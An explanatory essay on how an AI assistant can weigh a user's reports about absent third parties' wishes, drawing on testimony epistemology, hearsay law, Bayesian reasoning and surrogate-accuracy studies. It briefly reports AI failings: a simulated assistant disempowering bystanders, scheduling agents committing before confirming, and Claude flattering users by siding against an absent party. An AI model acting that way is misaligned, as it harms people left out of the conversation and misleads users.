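# Relying on a user's account of what other people want

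## What an assistant knows about people it never hears from

An AI assistant is a program, now usually running on a large language model, that answers questions and carries out tasks for a user. Users ask for many things that affect other people, such as an email to a colleague, a surprise for a partner or a date that has to suit a whole family. These third parties take no part in the conversation, and the assistant often learns what they want only from the user. Anything the user says about what a third party wants, said, feels or has agreed to is second-hand evidence, often from someone with a stake in the answer.

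Suppose Ana and her brother Ben share a holiday cottage. Ana writes to her assistant, which can use her email and calendar: "Ben is happy for me to have the cottage all August. Can you confirm that with the caretaker?" Sending the email takes seconds, but once the caretaker has it, she will plan the cleaning around Ana's dates and turn away anyone else who asks for August, possibly including Ben. The assistant has never communicated with Ben. To judge what he wants, it has only Ana's message, any messages from him in her inbox, and some general knowledge of how siblings share houses.

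### Five things Ana might mean

Ana could have concluded "Ben is happy for me to have it" in at least five ways, even though it sounds like one plain fact about Ben. Each of those ways can go wrong at a different point.

Ana may be passing on Ben's words, as in "Ben said on the phone on Sunday that I could have August." Her account could be misleading if she misheard or misremembered him, or if he didn't mean what he said. He may have said "a week in August", or he may have said exactly what she remembers but only to get off the phone.

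Or she may have inferred what Ben wants from what he does. She may be right that "Ben hasn't used the cottage in August for three years", and her calendar may confirm it, but her conclusion could still be wrong if he stayed away only when Ana's children had filled the house.

A prediction such as "Ben won't mind" has no event behind it at all. Nobody has put the question to Ben, so Ana has nothing to misremember. What can fail is her picture of him, or her knowledge of his plans this year. A description of character is a near neighbour: "Ben's easy-going, he never makes a fuss about the cottage." That can be true of Ben in general and useless for this particular August, when he was hoping to bring his new girlfriend. (People who never make a fuss sometimes mind a great deal.)

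A user may also give reported consent, a statement that a third party has allowed a particular act, such as "Ben has agreed that I can have it all August." This statement is about what Ben did, regardless of how he felt, and it tends to be wrong about scope or timing. Ben may have agreed to only two weeks, or he may have agreed in January and changed his mind in March. The law of permission determines whether his agreement binds him.

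Ana's original wording fits all five, and she may not have noticed herself which one she meant.

### Wish, interest and consent

Ben's wish is what he would choose or prefer, his interest is what would be good for him, and his consent is what he has agreed to. These often coincide, but suppose Ben longs to spend August mending the cottage roof, his doctor has told him to keep off ladders, and he said "fine, take it" to Ana because he owed her a favour. He wishes to keep the cottage for August, it is probably in his interest to give it up, and he has consented to give it up. "Ben is happy" is then false as a report of his wish, though Ana could reasonably defend it as a report of his interest or his consent. If she adds "he needs a rest from that place", the assistant learns what Ana thinks is good for Ben, but almost nothing about what he wants.

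*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) draws a similar distinction for users. An assistant might aim to satisfy someone's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests or values. These are different targets, since a person can, for instance, have wishes that are incompatible with their long-term health. The paper also warns that the preferences people reveal through their choices can be misinformed or adaptive, meaning roughly that people have adjusted them to what they expect to get. Ben may have stopped wanting August because Ana always has it. The assistant can ask a user which of these things matters, but it can't ask Ben because he isn't in the conversation.

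### Believing Ana and counting Ben

What the assistant does next depends on two separate judgements. The discount is how far the assistant stops short of fully believing Ana's report. The welfare weight is how much Ben's interests count in the decision once the assistant has formed a belief about them.

Suppose two assistants both send the email, and Ben loses the same holiday either way. The first gives Ben full consideration but takes Ana at her word. It misjudges the evidence, and a better sense of how reliable Ana is would have corrected the mistake. The second thinks Ben quite likely wants part of August but sends the email anyway, because Ben is not its user. It may have judged the evidence very well, and more information about Ben would not change what it does. An assistant can also make the opposite mistake and become suspicious of Ana because it wants to be fair to Ben. Ben's importance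 is a reason to care whether Ana is right, but it is not evidence about whether she is.

Decision theory also separates the weight given to Ben's welfare from the discount on Ana's word. The standard theory, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), uses one function to assign numbers to consequences and another to assign probabilities. The weight belongs to the first function and the discount to the second.

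Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, show that a missing welfare weight can by itself cause a lot of harm. In small simulated grid worlds with a user and a bystander, they trained an assistant that can move boxes to increase the user's empowerment, a measure of how much a person's own actions influence what happens next. The assistant's objective left out the bystander's empowerment. In 27 to 96% of the worlds, depending on the conditions, the bystander ended up with less influence than under a reference assistant. Misplaced trust cannot be the cause, because nobody tells the assistant anything about the bystander. The simulated people follow fixed rules and never adapt, and the percentages are weak evidence about real inboxes. Still, the rate varied a great deal with the assistant's objective even when the layout stayed the same. Yang and colleagues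 mention, but do not study, an objective that adds the bystander's empowerment with its own multiplier, which would in effect be a welfare weight.

Gabriel and colleagues want assistants to be "loyal but not too loyal" to their users, and they accept that the idea of an assistant allows some partiality. Ana's convenience may therefore count for somewhat more than Ben's. This partiality doesn't affect the discount, because being on Ana's side is no reason to think she is better informed about her brother. Gabriel and colleagues also doubt that weighing is always the right procedure, because people have rights that benefits to others do not simply outweigh. If Ben has a right to his share of the summer, giving his welfare a low weight does not cancel that right.

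### Mistaken, partial, self-serving

A sincere report can be mistaken. Ben said "August is fine" about the date for servicing the boiler, but Ana thought he meant the cottage.

A user's account can be partial. Ben said yes on the condition that he could have the last weekend, but Ana tells the assistant only that he said yes. The missing condition changes the meaning of his answer, and the assistant has no false statement to catch. In *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026), a study of how young adults in the United States imagine responsible AI for coping with emotions, an interviewee described people who talk to AI as "giving a small snapshot of what's going on with them". The study interprets such conversations as moving a two-way exchange into a private one, where the other people involved have fewer chances to add their side or respond to the user's version. These are participants'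 impressions and don't measure how much users omit, but the same concern applies to Ana. If she told a mutual friend that Ben was happy, the friend might run into Ben and hear his side, which the assistant can't do.

A user's account can also be self-serving. Ben said "I suppose so", but Ana, who has already invited friends for the second week, tells the assistant he is "happy". She may not be lying, or even aware that she has changed his answer. An account can be both incomplete and self-serving, since the condition a user forgets may well be the inconvenient one.

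### Bayes' rule and expected value

Bayes' rule gives a general way to work out how much a report should change the assistant's belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates it with American mortality figures. A person chosen at random from those alive in the United States on 1 January 2000 had a little under a 1% chance of dying that year. Of those who died, 57% were 75 or older, compared with under 6% of those who survived. A person was therefore about ten times more likely to be that old if they died than if they survived. This likelihood ratio measures how strongly the person's age counts as evidence that they died.

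The rule is then to multiply the starting odds (the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false) by the likelihood ratio. Here that raises the probability of death to about 8%. The person most likely survived despite the strong evidence, because the starting chance of death was so low.

The likelihood ratio is the probability that Ana would say "Ben is happy" if he is, divided by the probability that she would say it if he is not. If she is equally likely to say it in both cases, the ratio is one, and the assistant should believe the same thing about Ben as it did before she spoke. If she would hardly ever say it unless it were true, her report is strong evidence that he is happy. The starting odds come from everything else the assistant knows, such as who had the cottage in earlier summers. Two assistants could therefore agree about Ana's reliability but discount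 her report by different amounts because their starting odds differ.

Whether the assistant should send the email depends on the stakes as well as on how far it believes Ana. The usual way to combine the two is expected value. Its textbook form is expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility in *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines as the average of the utilities of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If Ana is right, sending the email settles her summer plans a day or two sooner. If she is wrong, Ben loses a holiday and the two of them quarrel. The assistant multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds the results, and does the same for alternatives such as asking Ana a question first. The discount on Ana's report affects the probabilities, and the weight given to Ben's welfare affects the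 values. An assistant can therefore sensibly act on a report it half doubts when a mistake would do little harm, say by tentatively adding the dates to Ana's own calendar, and hesitate over one it mostly believes when a mistake would do a lot of harm.

Critics of the theory object that people often have no precise probabilities to put in, and this objection fits the case rather well. Nobody can say to the nearest percentage point how likely Ben is to be happy, but the rough comparison is often enough.

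### One user, many people

Ana's request is ordinary, partly because of how developers build assistants. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies of what happens when an assistant for one person comes to involve more people. They call the underlying design, in which information and authority revolve around one primary user, the single-user assumption. The assumption extends to the standard chat format, which typically has a single "user" role for everything a human contributes, and to training, which commonly reduces people's feedback to one overall objective.

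The review uses "non-user" for someone who does not operate the assistant but is affected through information about them, through microphones and cameras, or through what the assistant says and does. Ben is a non-user in the first way, because Ana's emails, calendar and files contain a lot of information about him. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example, in which a journalist gave a chatbot WhatsApp messages containing other people's information and asked for help drafting an article. The paper also reports tests of eight openly available models on 97 invented scenarios about data that concerned several people at once. Six of the eight recognised more than 90% of the time that the data belonged to more than one person, but the right answer to that question was always yes. Seven scored below 74% on identifying who else the data concerned. The models are from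 the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, so the scores are a poor guide to current assistants.

Users also describe absent people when they ask for personal advice. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000, of which roughly 38,000 were requests for personal guidance. Of those, 12% were mainly about relationships, which makes some 4,500 conversations in which another person was probably the main topic. That count leaves out the bosses and children who come up under career and parenting. An automated classifier sorted the conversations, so the figures are approximate. One fault Anthropic describes is Claude agreeing outright that the other party was in the wrong when it had only the user's account.

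Researchers have paid this particular problem less attention than one might expect. Chen and colleagues extracted 118 separate risks from their 58 studies. When they classified the additional people involved, 81.3% of the classifications were for direct involvement, such as sharing an assistant or receiving its messages, and 18.7% were for indirect involvement. Ana's caretaker would fall in the first group and Ben in the second. The review sorts the risks into five domains:

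- errors about who is speaking and whose turn it is
- leaks of information between people
- failures to coordinate a group
- confusion over authority and resources
- social disruption

None of the five categories is named for the risk that a user's account of someone else is wrong. The largest by far, information leaks, has 52 of the 118 risks and concerns what an assistant might reveal about someone like Ben, not whether its information about him is true. The finding closest to Ana's case, filed under coordination, is that scheduling agents committed to plans before anyone had confirmed that everyone affected was available.

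These counts come from a young literature. Of the 58 studies, 38 date from 2026 and 30 are preprints. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the counts do not show how often anything happens in real use.

Designers can make an assistant suspicious of people other than its user. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) tested a set of instructions for an assistant that deals with other people on its user's behalf. The instructions describe the other party as an adversarial stranger, tell the assistant "You cannot verify any claim they make", and add that nothing the stranger says overrides the user's briefing. This is sound advice for haggling with a stranger, but it suits Ana's caretaker less well. Suppose the caretaker writes back that Ben has already asked for the last week of August. An assistant following those instructions would have to let Ana's version stand, even though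 the reply is evidence about Ben's wishes that does not depend on Ana's word.

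## Whether a person's word is enough reason to believe it

Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century over whether a person's saying something gives a hearer reason to believe it, or whether the hearer first needs a reason to believe the speaker. An assistant under standing orders to believe Ana and disbelieve the caretaker has skipped this question. Philosophers call anything one person tells another testimony, which includes Ana's message about the cottage. Reductionists hold that the hearer needs independent grounds for trusting the speaker, so that trust in testimony "reduces" to ordinary perception, memory and inference. Anti-reductionists hold that the hearer may believe the speaker by default unless there is a reason for doubt, called a defeater.

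### Hume's record of past reports

Reductionism goes back to David Hume's *Of Miracles* (1748). Hume argues that experience is our only guide to matters of fact, and that we learn that one thing goes with another only by repeatedly finding them together. He sees no reason to exempt testimony. He concludes that we trust what people say only because we have found that they mostly remember well enough, lean towards the truth and feel ashamed when caught lying. Trust should therefore vary with the record of each kind of report. A hundred cases on one side and fifty on the other leave us doubtful, while a hundred against one make us fairly sure.

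Hume gives an example close to Ana's message. In country towns, he writes, two young people of similar rank can hardly meet twice before the whole neighbourhood says they are engaged, because people enjoy being first with such news. He adds that sensible people wait for better evidence. The gossips are reporting what two absent people want, and they have no particular reason to lie, but reports of this kind are often wrong.

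The main objection to Hume's argument is that it seems to need a record nobody could compile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* credits this objection to the philosopher C. A. J. Coady. To establish that testimony is generally reliable, I would have to check a vast number of reports against the facts myself, and I don't have the time. If I use Bill's word to check Alice's, I need someone else to vouch for Bill, and so on without end or in a circle. An assistant built on a language model is in a worse position than any human to do this checking, because nearly everything it has learned about brothers and sisters comes from what people have written.

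### Elizabeth Fricker's narrower demand

In *Against Gullibility*, Elizabeth Fricker (1994) accepts that objection. She argues that a hearer needs grounds for trusting the particular speaker on the particular subject and occasion, but doesn't need to show that testimony in general is reliable.

Her argument divides trustworthiness into sincerity and competence. A speaker is sincere if she believes what she says, and competent if, were she to say such a thing sincerely on that occasion, she would be right. What she asserts is normally true if she is both. Either can fail, and on some subjects false statements are quite common. When a significant share of statements are false, we can't infer that one is true just because someone made it, so the hearer has to assess Ana before believing her. Ordinary hearers can do this because they know a good deal about people. They work out why this person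 would say this now, and the explanation usually shows them whether to believe her.

Fricker treats sincerity as the default, so a hearer who stays alert and notices no sign of deceit may take a stranger to be sincere without investigating them. She treats competence as the default only on matters people nearly always get right, such as their own name, where they work, what they had for breakfast and what they like. On other matters, the hearer needs to know something about the speaker's abilities and circumstances.

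This divides up the things Ana might have meant by "Ben is happy for me to have the cottage". If she is repeating what he said on Sunday, she is relying on a recent memory, which Fricker's default covers as long as the memory isn't too finely specified. The default might stretch to Ben having said something favourable about August, and less comfortably to his exact terms. If Ana means that Ben won't mind, she is making a claim about somebody else's mind. Ben gets the default on what Ben likes, and Ana doesn't. An assistant would want to know how close they are and when they last talked about the summer. (How often close relatives get such things right is an empirical matter.)

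Fricker's hearer also watches the speaker's manner for signs of untrustworthiness, which is the part of her theory that critics dispute most. Michaelian's *In defence of gullibility* (2010) argues from psychological research on lie detection that monitoring speakers works no better than trusting them blindly, though other researchers dispute this reading of the evidence. The dispute matters little to an assistant reading typed messages, since it has no face or tone of voice to watch. People's poor record at catching liars also doesn't show that it is useless to consider how Ana would know. Fricker herself thinks honest mistakes are harder to detect from someone's manner than lies are, and that spotting them takes knowledge of the speaker's situation. An assistant can therefore still use her theory without the part about manner.

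### Believing by default

Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume's, argues for the opposite view in a chapter reprinted in *The Philosophy of Reid*. He points out that trust can't start from a promise to be honest, because we would already have to trust the promise. He also denies that it starts from experience, because it would then grow as we gained experience, whereas small children are the most trusting people and become more cautious with experience. Reid concludes that we have a natural disposition to believe others, matched by a natural disposition to tell the truth. He says that even the greatest liars tell the truth a hundred times for every lie, and that nobody lies without some temptation. If we believed only what we had examined, most of us could not find reasons to believe a thousandth of what we hear. Reid therefore holds that we are naturally inclined to believe what we are told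 when we have no reason to doubt it.

Opponents reply that a disposition can be natural and still make people gullible. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagines that you find a notebook dropped by aliens, in which one of them has written, in what looks like English, that tigers have eaten some of their friends. You have no evidence for or against trusting the writer. If belief is the default, you should apparently accept the story, and most people find that absurd.

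Reid's argument has a different weakness in Ana's case. It is about lying, but Ana could mishear her brother without being tempted to lie. The part about hearers also doesn't carry over to an assistant. Reid thought that God had given people a level of trust that suited the mostly truthful people around them. An assistant's readiness to believe its users comes from how its developers trained it, so the strength of that readiness is no evidence about Ana.

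Another argument for the default starts from the knowledge we plainly have. Elizabeth Fricker finds it implicit in a 1973 article by Coady and sets it out in four steps:

1. People can gain knowledge from what others tell them, and often do.
2. A hearer cannot generally get independent confirmation that a given speaker is trustworthy.
3. So people gain knowledge in this way only if hearers have a right to trust an arbitrary speaker without evidence.
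4. So hearers have that right.

She accepts the first step but rejects the second, which she argues looks plausible only to someone who thinks that confirming one speaker requires first confirming testimony as a whole. Ana's assistant can check her old emails to see whether she was right about Ben's plans in earlier summers. If she was, the assistant has some evidence that Ana is reliable, even without proof that people in general tell the truth. The second step is much closer to the truth when the user is new and has no history to check.

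Tyler Burge argues from the nature of reason that we may believe what people tell us by default. Under his Acceptance Principle, as Graham (2016) presents it in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, a person is entitled to accept an intelligible proposition that someone presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. Burge takes a statement's intelligibility as a sign that a rational being produced it. According to *A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013), he then relies on two default entitlements, one to trust our own understanding of what we hear and one to trust the rationality of its source. Since reason aims at truth, he concludes, we may start by accepting what a rational source tells us.

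A rational person can have excellent reasons to lie, as someone who has already invited friends to a cottage does. Graham grants the Acceptance Principle for the sake of argument but thinks Burge fails to derive it from reason alone. The alternative explanation is that people reliably tell the truth because of contingent facts about human social life. A hearer might still not have to check those facts each time, but anyone designing an assistant would want to know whether they hold when one sibling speaks for another.

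Burge's entitlement also holds when what I am told is false. On Graham's account, I can be entitled to believe a lie, or even a habitual liar, as long as I have no reason to think anything is out of the ordinary. By this standard, the assistant's belief in Ana's account would be reasonable, but Ben would still lose his August.

### Interested parties and strangers

The two camps agree more about Ana's request than their theories suggest. She has something to gain, so Hume, Reid and Fricker all give reasons to check her report more carefully. Hume lists a witness's interest as a ground for suspicion, alongside contradiction, doubtful character, hesitation and insisting too forcefully. Reid thinks people lie only when tempted, and he counts witnesses' lack of personal interest among the things that can make their testimony irresistible. Fricker warns that even a generally trustworthy person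 can be less than reliable about something in which she is emotionally involved.

How much this should count depends on the kind of defeater. Fricker distinguishes evidence that a claim is false from a circumstance that only removes the right to presume it true. An email in which Ben asks for the last week of August would be the first kind. Ana's interest in having the cottage is the second kind, because it doesn't show that she is wrong but does mean the assistant shouldn't rely on her word without looking further. An assistant that treated every interest as evidence of falsehood would disbelieve most of its users, since people generally ask for things they want.

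Reductionists and anti-reductionists disagree about the case of a stranger with no known interest and no track record. In a standard example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you arrive in a new country and ask someone in the street for directions, and they tell you your hotel is three blocks away. You know almost nothing about this person, yet it seems perfectly reasonable to believe them. Anti-reductionists think this strongly supports their view. A reductionist can answer that the setting provides some evidence even when you don't know the speaker.

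For an assistant, the stranger might be a new user who writes, "My neighbour would love a surprise party. Help me plan one." Reid and Burge would have the assistant take this as true and start planning. Fricker would let it presume that the user is sincere, but she would want some reason to think the user knows what the neighbour likes. It would help a lot if the user added that the neighbour was thrilled with the surprise party her sister threw for her.

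Fricker's position is the better guide to these reports. The hotel example is persuasive largely because people tend to know where things are on their own street. If you asked the same stranger whether the man in the house opposite would enjoy a surprise party, a confident "yes" would be much weaker evidence, even though the stranger would be just as honest and you would know them no better. Some anti-reductionists hold a similar view, since they too require hearers to stay alert for defeaters. Fricker also notes that we check people's credentials more when a great deal depends on what they say, and much more depends on Ben's August than on a party.

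### Why second-hand words are weaker

If Ben tells the assistant his plans, the assistant will learn them only if Ben is sincere and knows his own plans, and the assistant understands him. If Ana passes on what Ben said, the same must be true of Ben, but Ana must also have heard, understood and remembered him correctly. She must then report his remarks sincerely, in words that the assistant understands as she meant them. If Ben's remarks were a good guide to his wishes nine times in ten, and Ana independently relayed such remarks correctly nine times in ten, both steps would go right only 81% of the time. These numbers are invented, but each step does add a chance of error. Hume recounts a similar argument from Archbishop Tillotson, who held that the apostles' testimony to miracles must weaken in passing from them to their disciples.

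Nor can the assistant question Ben. Ana may be able to supply his exact words, but only he can say whether he meant them.

Under Rule 802 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, courts exclude hearsay unless another rule or a statute allows it. Rule 801 defines hearsay as, roughly, a statement that someone made outside the current hearing and that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true. The usual reasons for excluding it are that the original speaker was not under oath, the jury cannot watch them speak and, above all, the other side cannot cross-examine them.

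Suppose Ana and the caretaker end up in court over a month's cancelled bookings, and Ben's attitude matters to the case. Ana testifies, "Mum told me Ben was happy about it." This is hearsay, and their mother isn't there to explain how she knew. "Ben told me he'd be glad for me to have August" is also hearsay, but Rule 803 makes an exception for a statement of the speaker's own state of mind at the time, including feelings and plans. "Yes, take August" need not be hearsay if it is offered only to show that Ben gave permission, because saying the words gives it. These legal distinctions resemble the one between Ben's wish and his consent. They also fit Fricker's view that people are good witnesses to their own tastes. The exception supports relying on what Ben says about his own mind, but it doesn't show that Ana is quoting him accurately, which the court tests by cross-examining her.

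Rule 804 adds exceptions for cases where the original speaker is unavailable, such as through death or serious illness. One covers the statement against interest, which so harmed the speaker's money or property, or so exposed them to legal liability, that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. Reid's remark about temptation explains this exception, since people rarely invent things that hurt them. Ben's giving up a month in a cottage he half owns looks like a mild example, though a judge might well want a greater sacrifice. But the exception depends on Ben's interest, so it doesn't support Ana, who gains by repeating what he said. The same reasoning would support her if she wrote, "Ben wants August himself, so I need to find somewhere else." The assistant could rely on that report more readily, and how much more would depend on its likelihood ratio.

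An assistant should not copy the rule itself, because its situation differs from a court's. A court can often summon Ben, and it can withhold a statement from a jury that might give it too much weight. It hears from two sides, each with a reason to expose weaknesses in the other's evidence, and it usually deals with events that are already over. Ana's assistant hears only her side and has to deal with her request now. If it excluded everything Ana said about Ben, it would often know nothing about him and couldn't help her choose his birthday present or a restaurant he might like. It can admit her report as evidence and still give it less weight than it would give Ben's own word.

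### Wronging Ana and silencing Ben

Doubting people too much can also wrong them. The philosopher Miranda Fricker (a different Fricker from Elizabeth) named one such wrong "testimonial injustice" in her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*. In her central cases, prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves, which wrongs her as someone who knows things. In a standard example, police officers disbelieve a witness because he is black.

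Suppose a woman looks after her father, who has had trouble speaking since a stroke, and she tells an assistant in clumsy English that he wants to move his Monday physiotherapy. If the assistant doubts her because of her English, it treats her unjustly. It also fails her father, because she may be the only person who can tell others what he wants. Doubting a user therefore doesn't always protect the absent person.

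In Ana's case, however, believing her is the bigger risk to her absent brother, Ben. Suppose the assistant writes to the caretaker that Ben has agreed, and Ben rings a week later to say that he never did. The caretaker may well believe the written confirmation over him. Ana's account is now the established one, and Ben has to argue against it before he can say what he wants.

Before that phone call, Ben is worse off because someone has settled a question about his wishes without hearing from him. This doesn't quite fit Miranda Fricker's definition, because he hasn't said anything to the assistant that could be disbelieved, and nobody has to be prejudiced against him. Her central cases also involve people who are given too little credibility, whereas the problem here starts with Ana being given too much.

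The two harms also differ in other ways. Ana is present when the assistant doubts her, so she can object, supply Ben's message, or give up and email the caretaker herself. Ben may not learn that anyone spoke for him until Ana's friends are staying in the cottage, and by then it may be too late to give him the month back. Also, not every doubt wrongs Ana. The assistant can fairly ask whether Ben meant the whole month if it asks because his answer could have been narrower than her summary, and if it would ask any user in her position the same question.

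However, if most users report other people's wishes honestly and accurately, a suspicious assistant will trouble many truthful people for each mistake it catches. If its suspicion falls mainly on people who write in a second language, or whose families don't work as its developers expect, the same users will have to prove themselves repeatedly. A small slight to Ana may matter less than Ben's lost holiday, but a designer also has to consider how often each kind of harm happens and to whom.

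## How well people know what those close to them want

The more often truthful people are right about what others want, the more often a suspicious assistant would trouble them for nothing. Suppose for now that Ana doesn't care who gets August and only wants to say what her brother would like. Researchers have measured how well people do this, mostly in medicine. When a patient is unconscious or has severe dementia, most American states direct doctors to a surrogate, usually a close relative, who is supposed to make the choice the patient would have made. This arrangement makes most sense if relatives know what the patient would have chosen.

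### Asking the patient and the relative separately

Researchers can't ask a patient in a coma whether a surrogate's answer is right, so they study patients who can still speak for themselves. They describe an imagined illness to the patient and ask whether he would want a particular treatment. Separately, they ask a relative, acting as surrogate, to predict his answer, and they count the matches. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) quotes a typical scenario, in which a major stroke has left the patient in a coma for months, breathing by machine and unlikely to wake. The question is whether doctors should try to revive him if his heart stops.

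The same three researchers had pooled 16 studies of this kind in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). The studies covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, who gave 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 68% of the time.

Later work has found a similar figure. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reviewed studies that included a scenario involving dementia or another loss of mental capacity. The median accuracy was 71%, and about half of the results were between 64% and 75%. Surrogates' accuracy ranged from an average of 39% in a study of 60 pairs to 100% in another study, but the 100% result came from eight pairs who had watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia and had only three kinds of care to choose from.

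Clayton and colleagues also describe studies of what patients value, rather than which treatment they would pick. In one, with 267 pairs, relatives generally knew which things mattered to the patient but underestimated the importance of 16 of 24 items. In another, relatives underestimated how much patients cared about not being a burden, about who helped them and about seeing other people. A sister could make the same mistake about a holiday, knowing that Ben likes the cottage in August but underestimating how much he would mind losing it.

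### What 68% is worth

Surrogates' 68% accuracy is somewhat better than the 50% expected from random guessing on a yes-or-no question. If their accuracy were 68% both for patients who wanted a treatment and for those who didn't, a prediction would have a likelihood ratio of about two (68 divided by 32).

Doing better than a coin flip is a weak test of how well relatives know what a patient wants. If nine in ten patients want antibiotics for pneumonia, a stranger who always says "yes" will be right 90% of the time. A harder test is whether a relative is right more often than a stranger who always names the most common choice.

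*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* (Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues, 2013) gives enough detail to run that test. The researchers interviewed 200 emergency patients who had not had a stroke, along with the companion each patient would want to decide for them, most often a spouse. Both heard four imagined stroke scenarios, and the companions rated how sure they were that the patient had made the same choice. In the table below, the column for the most common answer is calculated from the study's counts.

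| Choice | Companion matched the patient | Always naming the patients' most common answer | Companion's average certainty, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 8.4 |
| The drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% | 8.0 |
| The drug or an ordinary clinical trial | 74% | 78.5% | 7.8 |
| The drug or a trial that shifts patients towards the better treatment | 49% | 58% | 7.5 |

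The companions were less accurate than the stranger on all four choices. They were right 96% of the time on the first, but 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, and companions identified only one of the five who didn't. The comparison is a little unfair, because the stranger needs to know the most common answer in advance, and hardly anyone could have guessed it on the last choice. Bryant and colleagues also warn that the usual statistic for agreement beyond chance is misleadingly low when nearly everybody gives the same answer. Even so, the companions' high scores came mainly from choices on which most patients agreed.

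Frey, Hertwig and Herzog (2014), in *Surrogate Decision Making*, found the same pattern in 64 Swiss families. They picked one person in each family at random to play the patient and gave everyone 24 scenarios. The various ways of letting the family decide were right about 85% of the time in scenarios where more than two thirds of the "patients" wanted treatment, 70% where more than two thirds refused it, and 60% where opinion was divided. The gap between 85% and 70% arose because relatives who were unsure tended to say that the patient would want treatment.

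### Being chosen, and having talked about it

Two remedies seem obvious. Patients could choose their own surrogate, and they could tell that person what they want.

Letting patients choose who predicts their wishes doesn't seem to improve accuracy. The 2006 review found no improvement, and in the Swiss families, the person the patient would have picked was right 68% of the time, the relative the law would have appointed 70%, and a family member picked at random 67%. Pooling the family's opinions also made little difference. A joint discussion was right 71% of the time and a majority vote 72%.

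The evidence conflicts on whether discussing a patient's preferences beforehand makes surrogates more accurate. The 2006 review found no improvement, but *More Talk, Less Paper* (Sulmasy and colleagues, 1994) did. In that study, 50 pairs were asked about eight treatments in each of three scenarios, and surrogates got an average of 17 out of 24 right. Those who had discussed the patient's preferences did significantly better, by 29% on average according to Clayton and colleagues. Not going to church was associated with an even larger gain, 34%, which is a reason for caution about inferring causes from a sample of 50. In a 1998 study of 300 pairs, Sulmasy again found that surrogates who had talked about the subject in detail did better. Their odds of a correct answer were 1.89 times as high, enough to take someone from 60% right to about 74%.

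Other large studies, however, found that discussion did not make surrogates more accurate. Smucker, Houts and colleagues (2000), in *Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-sustaining Treatment Choices*, found no effect of discussion among 401 outpatients aged 65 or over and the surrogates they had chosen. In an analysis of 2,750 pairs, Clayton and colleagues found that discussion made surrogates less likely to say they were uncertain, but no less likely to be wrong.

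The word "discussion" probably covers too wide a range of conversations. A couple may have talked for an hour about feeding tubes, or one of them may have said "don't let me end up like that" during a television drama. A detailed talk about the specific decision should help, and Sulmasy's 1998 result is consistent with that, but a vague talk may only make people feel better informed. If Ana tells the assistant that she and Ben "have talked about the cottage", it matters whether they talked about using it this August.

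### Spouses, products and presents

Consumer researchers have studied less serious wishes by asking one partner to rate a set of products or activities, asking the other to predict those ratings, and calculating the correlation between the predicted and actual ratings. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the actual ratings, and 0 means there is no such relationship.

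In 1986, Davis, Hoch and Ragsdale had spouses predict each other's preferences for new product concepts, and the correlation between predicted and actual preferences was only 0.27. The following year, Hoch found a correlation of 0.51 for questions about a spouse's attitudes, interests and purchases. His participants' predictions for the average American consumer reached only 0.08, so they clearly knew something about their spouses. In 1997, Swann and Gill reported correlations of 0.57 for couples and 0.44 for college roommates for ordinary activities such as cleaning a room, going to a bar or playing a board game.

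The studies differ too much for a strict comparison, but the lowest figure is for products that neither partner had come across before. A husband who has watched his wife choose films for ten years can draw on memory when he picks the next one, but he has no comparable memories to help him with a gadget that doesn't exist yet.

Knowing someone well can make people worse at predicting what that person wants. Lerouge and Warlop (2006), in *Why It Is So Hard to Predict Our Partner's Product Preferences*, gave people feedback on what another person thought of particular products. People took in the feedback but did not use it when the other person was familiar. They relied instead on what they already believed about that person, which was less accurate. Ana might do this if Ben said last week that he was thinking of August by the sea and she dismissed it because she believes he never plans anything.

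### Starting from oneself

People often estimate another person's wishes by starting from their own, which psychologists call projection. Davis, Hoch and Ragsdale described spouses as making predictions this way: they started with their own preferences and then adjusted.

Medical surrogates also project their own wishes onto the people they decide for. Fagerlin and colleagues (2001), in *Projection in surrogate decisions about life-sustaining medical treatments*, asked surrogates what the other person would want and what they would want for themselves. One study involved 60 students and a parent of each, and the other 361 elderly outpatients and their chosen surrogates. In both, the predictions were closer to the surrogate's own wishes than to the other person's. Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is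 inadequate*, found much the same with 90 pairs of relatives in Saudi Arabia. Each person ranked 47 statements about the end of life by their own priorities and then as they thought their relative would. The predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with the predictor's own ranking and 0.42 with the relative's real one. The correlation with the relative's ranking fell to 0.26 once the researchers removed the part that came from the predictor's own views.

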